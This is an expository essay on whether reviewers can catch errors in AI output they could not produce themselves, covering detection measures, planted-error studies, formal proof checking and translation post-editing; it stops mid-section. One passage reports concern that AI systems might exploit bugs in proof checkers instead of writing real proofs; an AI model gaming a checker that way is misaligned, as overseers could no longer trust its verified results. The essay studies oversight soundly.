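# Can reviewers catch errors in AI output that they could not have produced correctly themselves?

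## What a review must do and how its success is measured

Human review of AI output means that a person checks what an AI system produces before anyone relies on it. Translation agencies, software firms, hospitals and schools work this way, and the reviewer often knows something about the field but could not do the work alone. For example, a manager in a housing department wants to know whether a rent subsidy reduced evictions. An AI system gives her a report with a regression (a statistical model that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others fixed), a chart and two pages of conclusions. If she approves the report, it goes to a minister. She has worked on housing for ten years and can read a chart, but she could not have chosen the statistical model or written the code, so she cannot check either by redoing the analysis.

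A *partially competent reviewer* can judge some features of an output but could not have produced a correct version unaided. Professions faced this problem long before AI. For example, an auditor who relies on a geologist's estimate of a mine's reserves cannot redo the geology. Australia's standard for such cases, the AUASB's *Using the Work of an Auditor's Expert* (2009), requires the auditor to understand the expert's field well enough to decide what work the expert should do and to evaluate the result. It is difficult to determine how much understanding is enough for that.

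A reviewer may know an analysis's subject, its purpose or its method. The manager knows the subject, so she would notice an eviction rate that is absurd for her city. She also knows the purpose, and would object if the minister had asked about families and the analysis covered single tenants. She doesn't know the method, so she cannot tell whether the model treats repeated evictions of one household properly. *The AQuA Book* (Government Analysis Function, 2025), British guidance for government analysts, makes a related distinction between verification (checking that the analysis is free of error and meets its specification) and validation (checking that it suits its intended use). Under this guidance, an "assurer" who must be independent of the analyst does the checking, and a separate approver scrutinises the work of both. When an AI system does the analyst's work and the manager alone looks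 at the result, she is both assurer and approver, and can validate the analysis much better than she can verify it.

Reviewers who are strong in one kind of knowledge can still miss errors that take another kind to spot. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), twelve people with teaching experience scored educational videos, including a biology video that placed the copying of DNA in the wrong stage of cell division. All twelve accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one remarked that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The AI system that the researchers were testing caught the mistake. According to *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), students who use chatbots can look up whether a cited reference exists, but they tend to miss flawed reasoning because spotting it takes expertise in the domain.

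People also tend to check what they know how to check. In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu and colleagues (2023) observed data analysts checking AI-generated analyses and concluded that experience in data analysis was often essential for following them. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) reports that participants who were comfortable with code read the code, while others relied on plain-language explanations or went back to the original data.

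### Four steps, and how each can fail

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes human oversight as a loop in which a person monitors a system, assesses the risk, decides, and intervenes. For a single output, this means the reviewer has to notice that something is wrong, locate the fault, judge how serious it is, and act. The reviewer can fail at any of these steps.

Beginners do worst at noticing errors. For *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (2025), Li, Song and colleagues built a chatbot for introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors. The 177 learners had an online textbook, a search engine, a button for reporting problems and a small bonus for using it. They still had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?*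 (2025). Some checked an answer only when it clashed with what they already believed, which works poorly for people who don't yet have many beliefs about the topic. Learners who encountered the errors got only 25 to 30% of the related practice problems right, compared with 60 to 66% in a group whose chatbot made no errors.

A reviewer may also reject a wrong output without knowing what is wrong with it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested language models as overseers of other models' recommendations and counted a "right-reason hit" only when the overseer named the criterion that the recommendation violated. An overseer that suspects everything will reject many wrong recommendations by accident. Naming the fault also matters when the reviewer is human, because a comment such as "something is off with the regression" gives very little help to whoever has to repair it. Reviewers often lack the material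 they need to locate a fault. *(Errors in statistical tests)3*, a commentary on epidemiology, points out that peer reviewers seldom see a paper's data or code.

The same commentary illustrates why seriousness needs its own judgement. Suppose an author prints 1.70 instead of 1.07. If the number is a chi-square statistic, an intermediate quantity in a significance test, the slip matters little. If it is a relative risk, the reader believes that an exposure raises the risk of disease by 70% when the true figure is 7%. The two misprints look identical to someone who does not know what the quantities mean. Serious errors may also be a minority of all errors. *Errata for trial publications are not uncommon, are frequently not trivial* graded 38 errors that journals had corrected in reports of clinical trials, and found 6 major, 20 minor and 12 trivial.

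Then the reviewer has to act, which according to Gaube and colleagues requires authority, the relevant skill, willingness, and an intervention that is feasible without taking too much time or money. A partially competent reviewer usually cannot write the correct version, so acting means rejecting the output or passing it to someone who can. If an employer rewards fast approval, even a reviewer with firm doubts may do neither. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite available evidence against it, can interfere with this step and every earlier one.

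### Hit rate, false alarm rate, residual error rate and d′

Suppose that an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong, and that a reviewer either flags or accepts each one.

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Correct outputs | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Four measures describe this reviewer's work:

- Hit rate (H) = wrong outputs flagged ÷ all wrong outputs = 30 ÷ 50 = 60%
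- False alarm rate (F) = correct outputs flagged ÷ all correct outputs = 95 ÷ 950 = 10%
- Residual error rate = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all outputs accepted = 20 ÷ 875 = 2.3%
- d′ (read "d prime") = z(H) − z(F) = 0.25 − (−1.28) = 1.53

The function z converts a proportion into the point on the standard bell curve that has that proportion of the curve below it, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0 and z(10%) is −1.28. The measure d′ is the difference between the hit rate and the false alarm rate after z has converted both.

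The measure d′ comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception, such as whether a listener could tell a tone from silence. The theory assumes that each output raises some degree of suspicion in the reviewer, who flags it when the suspicion passes a threshold. Wrong outputs raise more suspicion on average than correct ones, and d′ is the gap between the two averages. A d′ of zero means the reviewer cannot tell wrong outputs from correct ones. Values up to about 2 are typical, according to *Computing dprimes and betas*, a guide from the MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge.

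d′ is useful because hit rates alone mix ability with caution, as Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) explain in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*. If our reviewer lowered her threshold and flagged 30% of correct outputs, she would catch about 84% of the wrong ones with the same d′. If she flagged only 5% of correct outputs, she would catch about 46%. Her ability to tell wrong outputs from correct ones is the same in all three cases. The calculation assumes that suspicion follows a bell curve with the same spread for wrong and correct outputs, which we cannot test with simple accept-or-flag data.

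Overall accuracy is a much worse guide. The reviewer in the table correctly judged 30 wrong outputs and 855 correct ones, so her accuracy is 88.5%. A colleague who approves everything without reading it catches no errors but scores 95%, because 950 of the 1,000 outputs were correct. When errors are rare, accuracy depends mostly on how the reviewer judges correct outputs, so missed errors barely lower it.

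For people who use the accepted outputs, the residual error rate is the most important measure. Here review reduced it from 5% to 2.3%, a worthwhile improvement, but the reviewer still approved 20 wrong outputs. Someone with more knowledge also has to check all 125 flagged outputs, 95 of which were correct. The residual error rate excludes flagged outputs, so it will understate the errors in the final results if the reviewer "corrects" some of those 95 into errors.

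Definitions of terms such as "hit" vary between studies. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a hit means accepting correct AI advice, and a false alarm means accepting incorrect advice.

### The ideal test

None of these measures shows what the reviewer could have done alone. To find that out, a researcher would have each person attempt an item unaided, then review an AI answer to a different item of the same type and difficulty. For the wrong AI answers, the results form a two-by-two table.

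| | Did detect the error | Did not detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Could produce a correct answer | caught, within own ability | missed, within own ability |
| Could not produce a correct answer | caught, beyond own ability | missed, beyond own ability |

The bottom row covers people who could not have produced the correct answer themselves. Such a person may well catch the error and land in the left-hand cell, since recognising a wrong answer is sometimes easier than finding a right one. But a person who rejects everything unfamiliar will land there too. The same people therefore have to review correct AI answers as well. Their hit rate (the share of wrong answers they reject) is evidence of real detection only if it clearly exceeds their false alarm rate (the share of correct answers they reject).

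The top row is needed as a baseline because people who can do the work also miss many errors. *Keep calm and carry on* recounts an experiment in which researchers added nine major errors to each of three medical papers and sent them to reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. Between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each paper and found, on average, about three of the nine errors or fewer. *The Peer Review Process* describes a similar experiment from 1998, in which no reviewer found more than five of eight errors. Many of these reviewers presumably could have written a sound paper of the same kind. Without these results for comparison, a 30% hit rate among partially competent reviewers would look dismal rather than ordinary.

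Reviewers' unaided ability is better tested on a matched item than on the one they will review, because a first attempt changes the review that follows. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* describes an experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images and then saw an AI estimate. The experts gave more weight to an inaccurate AI estimate when it agreed with their own initial error. An unaided attempt at the same item can thus entrench a mistake or, if it is right, give the reviewer an answer to compare against. A single matched item is a noisy measure of ability, because people slip on things they can do and guess right on things they cannot, so each person needs several.

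The experiment by Dong and colleagues comes close to this design. Twelve experts scored every video blind on ten criteria, then saw the AI system's scores, some of which the researchers had replaced with wrong ones. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted wrong scores and 10% of the correct ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. But they were reviewing videos they had already scored, and the 44% combines experts whose own blind score was right with experts whose blind score was wrong, so the experiment cannot fill the bottom row of the table. The experts revised their own scores only 21% of the time after seeing a planted error, which Dong and colleagues interpret as a sign that people detect problems without changing their ratings. That interpretation seems doubtful, since a rater who sees that the AI score is wrong has good reason to keep their own.

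Most studies use stand-ins for unaided ability, such as language proficiency, years of experience or stage of training, rather than measuring it item by item. A stand-in describes a person's average ability, but the question is about particular items. Trainees can do the easy cases alone, so some of the errors they catch are in work they could have done. Experienced staff meet cases beyond their ability, so some of the errors they miss are in work they could not have done. Both kinds of misclassification shrink the measured difference between groups. Similar catch rates among juniors and seniors therefore do not show that being able to do the work makes no difference. Years of experience also bring confidence and familiarity with the tools, which can affect a review whether or not the person could have produced the answer.

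### What planted errors leave out

Nearly every hit rate depends on someone knowing where all the errors are, and in ordinary work nobody does. *To Err Is Human* (2025), for example, describes an AI system for finding mistakes in published AI papers. Researchers checked the 316 mistakes the system reported and confirmed 263 of them. They couldn't count the mistakes it had missed in the same way, so they estimated its hit rate by inserting 90 mistakes themselves, of which it found 60%. Planting errors solves the counting problem but creates two others.

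Experiments contain far too many errors, so the error rate that remains after review in an experiment cannot carry over to an office where errors are rarer. In the detection analysis by Dong and colleagues, 26 of 106 AI scores, about a quarter, were planted errors. By comparison, *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) found errors in 7% of AI feedback on statistics exams. If a reviewer catches 60% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of correct outputs, 2.3% of accepted outputs are wrong when 5% were wrong at the start, and 31% are wrong when half were.

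A hit rate measured at one error rate may not hold at another either, because people flag less when there is less to find. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening over nine months, slowly enough that only about 1% of all cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 cases in one session, with cancer in half of them, they missed 12%. The settings also differed in other ways, since the radiologists knew the later session was a study, but the pattern is general in visual search. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that when targets are rare, people demand much more evidence before reporting one, while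 d′ on average shows no reliable change. They found no significant difference between novices and professionals in this shift. The effect was larger in experiments that told people after every trial whether they had been right. Few reviewers get that feedback at work, so laboratory figures may overstate the effect there. These studies all concern searching images, so it is a reasonable guess, but still a guess, that people who read reports or code raise their threshold by as much.

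The other problem is the kind of errors researchers plant. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI systems are likely to make errors unlike those of humans, which reviewers may struggle to identify. The mistakes researchers invent may be the kind a person would make and look for. The size of the error also matters. In the study by Dong and colleagues, experts caught 29% of planted scores that were off by two points on a five-point scale and 55% of those off by four. The researchers planted no errors smaller than two points. They also dropped any candidate error that a rater could not verify from the video alone, which is fair to the raters but removes the errors that most need knowledge the reviewer lacks. A mistake like the misplaced copying of DNA, which all twelve had let through, would have been dropped.

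## When checking is easier than producing, and when it is not

A partially competent reviewer is useful only if checking takes less skill than producing, which is true of some tasks. For example, 8,633 is the product of two primes. To find them by hand, you would divide by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on until you reached the 24th prime, 89. Checking that the answer is 89 × 97 takes one multiplication. Each extra digit roughly triples the number of divisions this method may need but makes the multiplication only slightly longer. According to *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024), a computer can confirm the factors of a product of two 1,000-digit primes in a split second, but finding them is practically impossible. Similarly, someone who has never finished a Sudoku can still check that a filled grid keeps the printed clues and that every row, column and box contains each digit once.

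Computer scientists place such problems in a class called *NP*. A yes-or-no question belongs to NP if every "yes" has a certificate, a piece of evidence that a computer can check in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the question's length. The number 89 is a certificate for the question "does 8,633 have a factor between 2 and 92?" The class *P* contains the questions that a computer can answer in such a time without being given a certificate. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that some answers are quick to check but slow to find, but nobody has proved it.

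The theory of NP gives only limited support for human review. NP is defined as the class of problems whose "yes" answers can be checked quickly with the right evidence, and the theory doesn't show whether a policy report resembles those problems. The evidence for a "yes" answer also may not settle related questions. A filled grid proves that a sudoku has a solution, but not that it has only one, and nobody knows a short, quickly checkable proof of uniqueness that works for grids of every size. "This report contains no errors" is a similar claim, because it rules out every possible error, just as uniqueness rules out every other solution.

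The everyday versions of the argument have similar limits. Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, observes that engineers need years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, while checking that the site works is quick. But a user can see that the photos load without learning how the site stores passwords. People also find it easier to recognise an answer than to recall it, though this depends on the alternatives. Someone who cannot recall the capital of Australia may pick Canberra when the other options are Paris and Tokyo, but get it wrong when Sydney is on the list.

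A better argument is that one flaw is enough to reject. Euler conjectured in the eighteenth century that no fifth power is the sum of four others. In 1966 Lander and Parkin published a counterexample:

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

Some results that take a computer search to find can be checked with a calculator. Similarly, in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike says that it is much easier to confirm a software bug someone has pointed out than to discover it. Reviewers who work alone have to find the bugs themselves.

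### The Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI system. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, a function that encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that this gives the best possible bound on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. Alpöge released no paper with the argument written out, only 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for formal proofs. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively at the level of the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic, which in practice means by computer.

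A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had confirmed that Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, states the hypothesis correctly, that Alpöge's code compiles, that it proves exactly Mathlib's statement, and that the proof is valid. Software did nearly all the checking for the last three. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) describes repeating the checks on his university's servers, where a second, independently written checker examined about 1.5 million declarations and found no errors.

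None of this required the ability to prove the hypothesis, or even to follow the argument. Rubinstein, a number theorist, could confirm the proof well before he could explain it. He also wrote a guide to the proof with the help of AI systems, but its second draft, at 265 pages, still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove.

An ordinary written proof is much harder to check. On the day of Alpöge's release, Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's draft proof of a more general form of the hypothesis, written without AI, in *Hurried Announcement* (2026). Brian Conrad, whose judgement Vakil trusts, had studied the draft for months, and it was "so far looking good". The draft was 940 pages long, and within hours readers using AI models had reported problems in it, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

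When a machine checks a proof, people have to trust the machine. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers in 2026, and that some people worried an AI system might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had not seen an AI system try this without being told to. Lean's developers recommend running several independent checkers, and Breitner built one that comes with a formal proof that it is correct. That checker was used on Alpöge's proof.

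A person still has to judge whether the formal statement means what it should. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example on his blog Xena, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Two lines of Lean appear to state Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, so a = b = c = 0 makes the statement false, and the checker would reject any attempted proof. If the statement were instead weaker than intended, the checker would accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

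Reading the statement can be a large job. Axiom, an AI company, announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them carefully. He also looked at 290 mathematical results that OpenAI had published with Lean code. In about 38 cases, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so.

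The Riemann hypothesis was an unusually good case because machines could check the new proof without anyone having to interpret a new statement. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had given a formal statement of the hypothesis more than a year before the proof, so experts had time to examine it and nobody could have shaped it to fit Alpöge's argument. Five days after the proof, Anthropic staff posted a 76,000-line version, and Rubinstein notes that its theorem statements were identical to the originals.

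### Tasks nobody can specify

Most work has no such statement to check against. Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, argues from this that verification is generally hard. He expects that if he researched a random object in his house in depth, such as the keyboard or the refrigerator, he would find flaws that he hadn't noticed and would gladly have paid to fix. Buyers don't know to look for these flaws, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. He expects the same problem when people delegate AI safety research to AI systems. Software is a partial exception because formal tools can check code against a specification, but Wentworth argues that writing the specification takes at least as much work as writing the code.

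Computability theory gives an extreme case of checking being harder than producing. Anyone can write a program that halts, such as one that prints a word and stops, but Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can decide for every possible program whether it halts. One reply to Wentworth argues that this matters outside mathematics because people who produce something can stay within the part of the field they understand, while people who check it have to deal with whatever someone else chose to do.

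A reviewer who cannot follow a program can send it back and ask for a simpler one. Good code reviewers sensibly do this, but it raises the false alarm rate and misses wrong outputs that look clear. Another commenter reports mostly discovering good features in popular products, often clever ideas that a buyer would never have thought of.

I doubt the refrigerator is evidence that producing is easier than checking, since almost nobody who overlooks its faults could build a better one. It does show that a buyer can be right to delegate and still end up with faults that nobody caught. How much this matters depends on the harm a missed error does, which is small for a keyboard. Wentworth thinks his view can be tested, but only by researching a great many products in depth, which he has not done.

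### Does judging take the same skill as doing?

Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, argued that the skills people need to perform well in a field are often the same ones they need to judge their own or anyone else's performance. In four studies, they tested Cornell undergraduates on humour, logic and grammar and asked them to compare themselves with their peers. On grammar, the bottom quarter scored on average at the 10th percentile and placed their ability at the 67th. In the last study, some students received a short lesson in logic, and the weakest of them then judged more accurately which answers they had got wrong.

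The statistical criticism concerns the gap between scores and self-ratings. The bottom quarter of any group necessarily averages about the 12th percentile. If all students rated themselves at the 65th percentile, whatever their ability, the weakest would seem far too confident and the strongest too modest. Krueger and Mueller (2002) argued that regression to the mean and most people's tendency to rate themselves above average together produce this pattern. Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020) tested the intelligence of 929 people with methods that avoid this problem and found almost no sign that the less able judged themselves less accurately. But Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021) repeated the grammar and logic studies with several thousand people and concluded that weak performers really are worse at telling whether their answers are right.

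A less famous part of the grammar study is more relevant to reviewers. Some weeks later, Kruger and Dunning asked 36 students from the top and bottom quarters to grade five tests that other students had taken. The correlation between the grades they gave and the true scores averaged 0.66 in the top group and 0.37 in the bottom group. The criticism of the self-ratings doesn't apply here, because the students were judging other people's work. The weaker students were worse graders, but their grades were still informative. The study was small, and the grammar test asked students to judge whether part of a sentence was correct or needed one of several rewordings. It therefore compares good and bad judges of grammar, and doesn't show whether someone who writes badly can recognise good writing.

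Reviewers who cannot judge a piece of work may still be able to judge its source. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence: the arguments the experts give, how many other experts agree with each, what third parties such as credentialing bodies say about them, their interests and biases, and their track records. A novice who cannot assess an expert's premises may still notice that one expert answers every objection and the other does not. Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence, because anyone can eventually check some expert claims. For example, a novice who cannot calculate when an eclipse will occur can still see whether an astronomer predicted it correctly.

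Some of this applies poorly to AI. A chatbot can answer every objection fluently whether or not it is right. Goldman also warned that agreement among experts adds little if they all defer to the same person, and AI systems trained on much the same text may share errors for a similar reason. Track records do apply, since anyone can collect a system's error rate on a type of task. A reviewer can use that rate to judge how far to trust the system in general, but not to identify which of 1,000 outputs are wrong.

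### Measurements on AI verifiers

Researchers can measure the link between solving problems and judging answers much more thoroughly in AI models than in people. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 language models on 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning. Each model then judged answers from all 15 models without seeing the correct answer. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and are far weaker than today's best.

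Models that solved more problems were generally better judges, but the relationship depended on the difficulty of the problems. On problems of medium difficulty, the correlation between solving and judging was above 0.9. On hard mathematics problems, judging improved with solving ability at first, then levelled off at a balanced accuracy of about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of wrong answers rejected and the share of correct answers accepted.

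As problems got harder, verifiers rejected more correct answers, but the share of wrong answers they caught showed no clear trend. Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers tended to solve the problem themselves and compare the results. On hard problems, in 39% of the cases where a verifier rejected a correct answer, its own solution contained a mistake. A person who half-knows how to do a calculation probably runs the same risk when checking an answer by redoing the work.

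The share of wrong answers that verifiers caught depended mostly on which model had produced them. One verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from a weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from a stronger one, Qwen3-32B. The comparison used problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so the stronger model's errors were not simply errors on harder problems. Weak models contradicted themselves or made other surface mistakes, while strong models made an early error and then reasoned consistently from it.

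I think this is the most worrying result for human review, although no people took part. If it holds for human reviewers, a better AI system makes fewer errors, but its reviewers catch a smaller share of them. That share would fall most for reviewers who rely on surface signs such as contradictions, which are the signs a partially competent reviewer can best see. However, the problems all had definite answers, and the verifiers had only the text, with no way to look anything up or query the other model.

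### Questioning the producer

Questioning an AI can help reviewers catch its errors under fairly strict conditions. In computer science, an interactive proof lets a weak verifier question a powerful but untrusted prover and be unlikely to accept a false claim. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, adapt the idea to a person who makes mistakes while questioning a language model. The claim must be either true or false and stay fixed during the review. Each check needs a known limit on how often it would pass a false claim, whatever the model answers, and the application must supply a limit on how often the person carries out the check wrongly. The person accepts the claim once enough checks have passed to meet a threshold set in advance, and rejects it as soon as one fails or time runs out. Questions that only ask for clarification do not count as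 evidence.

In their example, an organiser has to decide whether a conference schedule is free of conflicts. She picks requirements at random and compares each with the records of speakers and rooms. If the schedule breaks 20 of 100 requirements, 13 random checks give her a better than 95% chance of finding a conflict. If it breaks only one, she needs 95 checks for a 95% chance, so she might as well do all 100.

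Some tasks allow a check that is likely to reveal an error anywhere in the output, whereas a single conflict in a schedule shows up only if the organiser happens to look at it. Suppose a model claims that multiplying two large matrices (tables of numbers) A and B gives C. Freivalds' test picks a random column r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr, which takes far less arithmetic than computing AB. If C is wrong in even one entry, the two results differ at least half the time. Five rounds leave at most a 1 in 32 chance of accepting a wrong product.

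More checks also mean more chances to reject good work. If the organiser gets each check right 95% of the time and rejects the schedule after any apparent failure, she may accept a faultless schedule only about half the time after 13 checks. Zhang and colleagues prove that several small checks can still meet both error targets where one large check with the same total effort cannot, if splitting the work makes each check easy enough. They illustrate this with matrix multiplication, using assumed figures for how hard each check is. In their simulations, which used language models to produce and verify answers, the answers that the verifier accepted without revision were more accurate for some pairs of models but not for others. Nobody has yet measured the human error rates that the theory depends on.

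### Tasks that suit a partially competent checker

The manager in the housing department can check the number of evictions in her report against the court's records. She understands that standard, the comparison takes minutes, and if the numbers differ she can show the fault to anyone. She can also check how the code handles repeated evictions of one household, even though she could not write that code herself. She can pick households at random, ask the AI system to show how it counted each one, and compare the answers with the case files. If the code mishandles a fifth of all households, checking 14 files gives her a better than 95% chance of seeing at least one mistake. If it mishandles one in a thousand, she will almost certainly miss the error with a sample that size, though an error that rare may not change the conclusion.

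Checking a sample of files would not expose a poor choice of statistical model, which can bias the estimated effect of the subsidy even when every household's record is correct. She could ask the AI system to justify its choice and would probably get a fluent answer, but she has no way to test that answer. For that part of the report she needs a statistician, or at least a reason to trust the system's record on similar analyses.

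## Correcting translations without command of both languages

Someone who reads only English can tell whether an English translation reads well, but needs the original to tell whether it is right. Translation researchers call the first quality *fluency*, meaning that the text is well formed in its readers' language, and the second *adequacy*, meaning that it carries the content of the original.

Only some translation errors are noticeable from the English alone, as two examples from an experiment in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) show. In one, the English reads "I touched the white speakers hanging from the aol", where the last word should be "tree". Any English reader can see that something is wrong. In the other, "Vi una historia cobrar vida" is translated as "I saw history come to life". *Historia* can mean history or story, and here it means a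 story, but the English reads naturally, so a reader would have no reason to check the Spanish.

Popović (2020), in *Relations between comprehensibility and adequacy errors in machine translation output*, measured how often readers miss translation errors when they cannot see the original. Native speakers of Croatian or Serbian, all fluent in English, read 222 machine-translated film and product reviews without the English and marked whatever they could not understand. About two weeks later, they compared the same reviews with the originals and marked every change of meaning. Of the words they marked as seriously wrong, they had understood 30% without trouble on the first reading and another 25% with only slight trouble. In one review, the ghost of a mummy was mistranslated as the ghost of somebody's mother.

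If a "cannot understand this" mark counts as a flag, these readers flagged 45% of the wrong words and about 6% of the others. More than half of the words they flagged were correct or nearly correct, often because a nearby mistake had confused the readers. Omissions were the hardest errors to see, and readers noticed only about one in nine before they had the original.

Many people who rely on translations at work don't have command of both languages. Carpuat, Asscher and colleagues (2025), in *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation*, cite a survey of 2,520 British public service professionals, a third of whom had used machine translation in their jobs. Few had any formal training in it.

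### Editing without the source language

Until neural networks became the standard method of machine translation in the 2010s, most systems built sentences using statistics about short phrases, and the results were often clumsy. Correcting such output is called post-editing. Several researchers tried *monolingual post-editing*, in which the editor knows only the language of the translation.

Koehn (2010), in *Enabling Monolingual Translators*, recruited ten students in Edinburgh who knew neither Arabic nor Chinese and gave each eight short machine-translated news stories to correct. For half of the stories, the students had only the machine's translation. For the other half, the software also offered alternative translations of words and phrases and suggested ways to complete a sentence. Judges compared each edited sentence with a professional translation and accepted it only if it was fluent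 and had the same meaning. The students got 35% of the Arabic sentences and 28% of the Chinese ones right. Other professional translations scored only 61% for Arabic and 66% for Chinese by the same standard. The extra options raised the students' Chinese score from 26% to 30% but made no real difference for Arabic.

Scores varied widely around the averages, both by student and by story. One student got half the sentences right in both languages, while another got 12% right in Chinese. The students came close to the professionals on a story about Iraqi security forces, but got fewer than one sentence in five right on one about the genetics of irregular heartbeats.

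Koehn thought that knowledge of the subject explained part of this spread. A reader who follows football, for example, can tell which interpretation of a garbled sentence makes sense. In one football story, the machine translation referred to "the united states and kai in the americas cup final performance". One student worked out that the next match, against Colombia, would probably be the last appearance in the tournament for the American team and its goalkeeper, Keller. Another student had Colombia and the United States both ending up in the cup "as the final performance".

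Knowledge of the subject cannot recover information lost in machine translation. The system had turned a man's name, Johndroe, into "Strong zhuo", and knowing about North Korea's reactors would not help a reviewer recover it. But such knowledge can expose errors that bilinguals make. One of the professionals gave two days of rain in Mumbai as 243 centimetres instead of 243 millimetres, a figure that anyone who knows about rainfall would question. Some of the students also got that number wrong.

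In *Monolingual Post-Editing by a Domain Expert is Highly Effective for Translation Triage* (2014), Schwartz tested how well an editor who knew the subject but no French could correct machine translations of a French research article on the machine translation of literature. The editor worked from three machine versions of each of the article's 241 segments (mostly sentences) and labelled each segment "confident", "verify", "partially unsure" or "completely unsure". All segments not labelled "confident" went to a bilingual. The editor was confident about 209 segments (86.7%), and a bilingual judge found that 202 of those (about 97%) fully conveyed the meaning of the French.

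These numbers are far better than Koehn's, but they come from one editor and one article, and French is much closer to English than Arabic or Chinese is. Nobody rated the 209 machine translations before the editor corrected them, so the experiment gives a residual error rate of about 3% but not the share of errors the editor caught. If most of the translations were already right, the editor may have had few errors to catch.

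Schwartz also found signs that some earlier results were inflated. Eight monolingual editors had corrected translations from Russian. Judges accepted 71% of the corrected sentences that were originally written in English and translated into Russian for the test, but only 57% of those originally written in Russian.

Passing hard sentences to a bilingual person works only if the editor can tell which sentences are hard. Three of the seven mistakes the editor made with confidence were serious. Two contained garbled English that the editor could have noticed, but the third was smooth. The English read only that current techniques "continue to improve", while the French meant that they make it possible to produce translations of ever-improving quality.

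In *Monolingual post-editing*, Nitzke (2016) doubts that correcting translations without knowing both languages is a sound practice. The quality of the result remains uncertain unless someone who knows both languages checks it. A bilingual who receives only the difficult sentences may lack the context to translate them, and a subject expert may cost as much as a translator who knows the subject.

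Nitzke's experiment shows that even people who know both languages leave more errors of content in a translation when they edit it without the original. Twelve professional translators and twelve translation students translated some short texts from English into German from scratch. They edited machine translations of the others, some with the English text and some without it. Surface errors such as spelling and grammar were about equally common in all three tasks. Errors of content averaged 0.30 per text when the editors had the English and 2.23 when they did not. More experienced translators did no better.

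All of the editors knew English, so the gap comes from not having the English text rather than from a lack of skill. One English sentence said that the Sudanese government included a minister charged with crimes against humanity. An editor who couldn't see the English changed the translation to say that the government had been invited to a ministerial meeting on crimes against humanity. The edited sentence was grammatical and almost plausible, but it gave the opposite impression from the original.

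Editing without the original can also damage a correct translation. Nitzke summarises a 2013 experiment by Mitchell, Roturier and O'Brien in which evaluators compared edited German segments with the raw machine output. Monolingual editing made 67% of segments more fluent and 12% less fluent. It brought 43% closer to the original's meaning but moved 28% further from it.

### The museum experiment

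Most people who check translations know some of the other language, which places them between Koehn's students and Nitzke's translators. In translation research, the closest thing to a direct test of such reviewers is a study by Xiao and colleagues at Planet Word, a language museum in Washington, D.C. Of the 452 visitors whose answers they analysed, 63 reported no Spanish, 353 some and 36 a high level.

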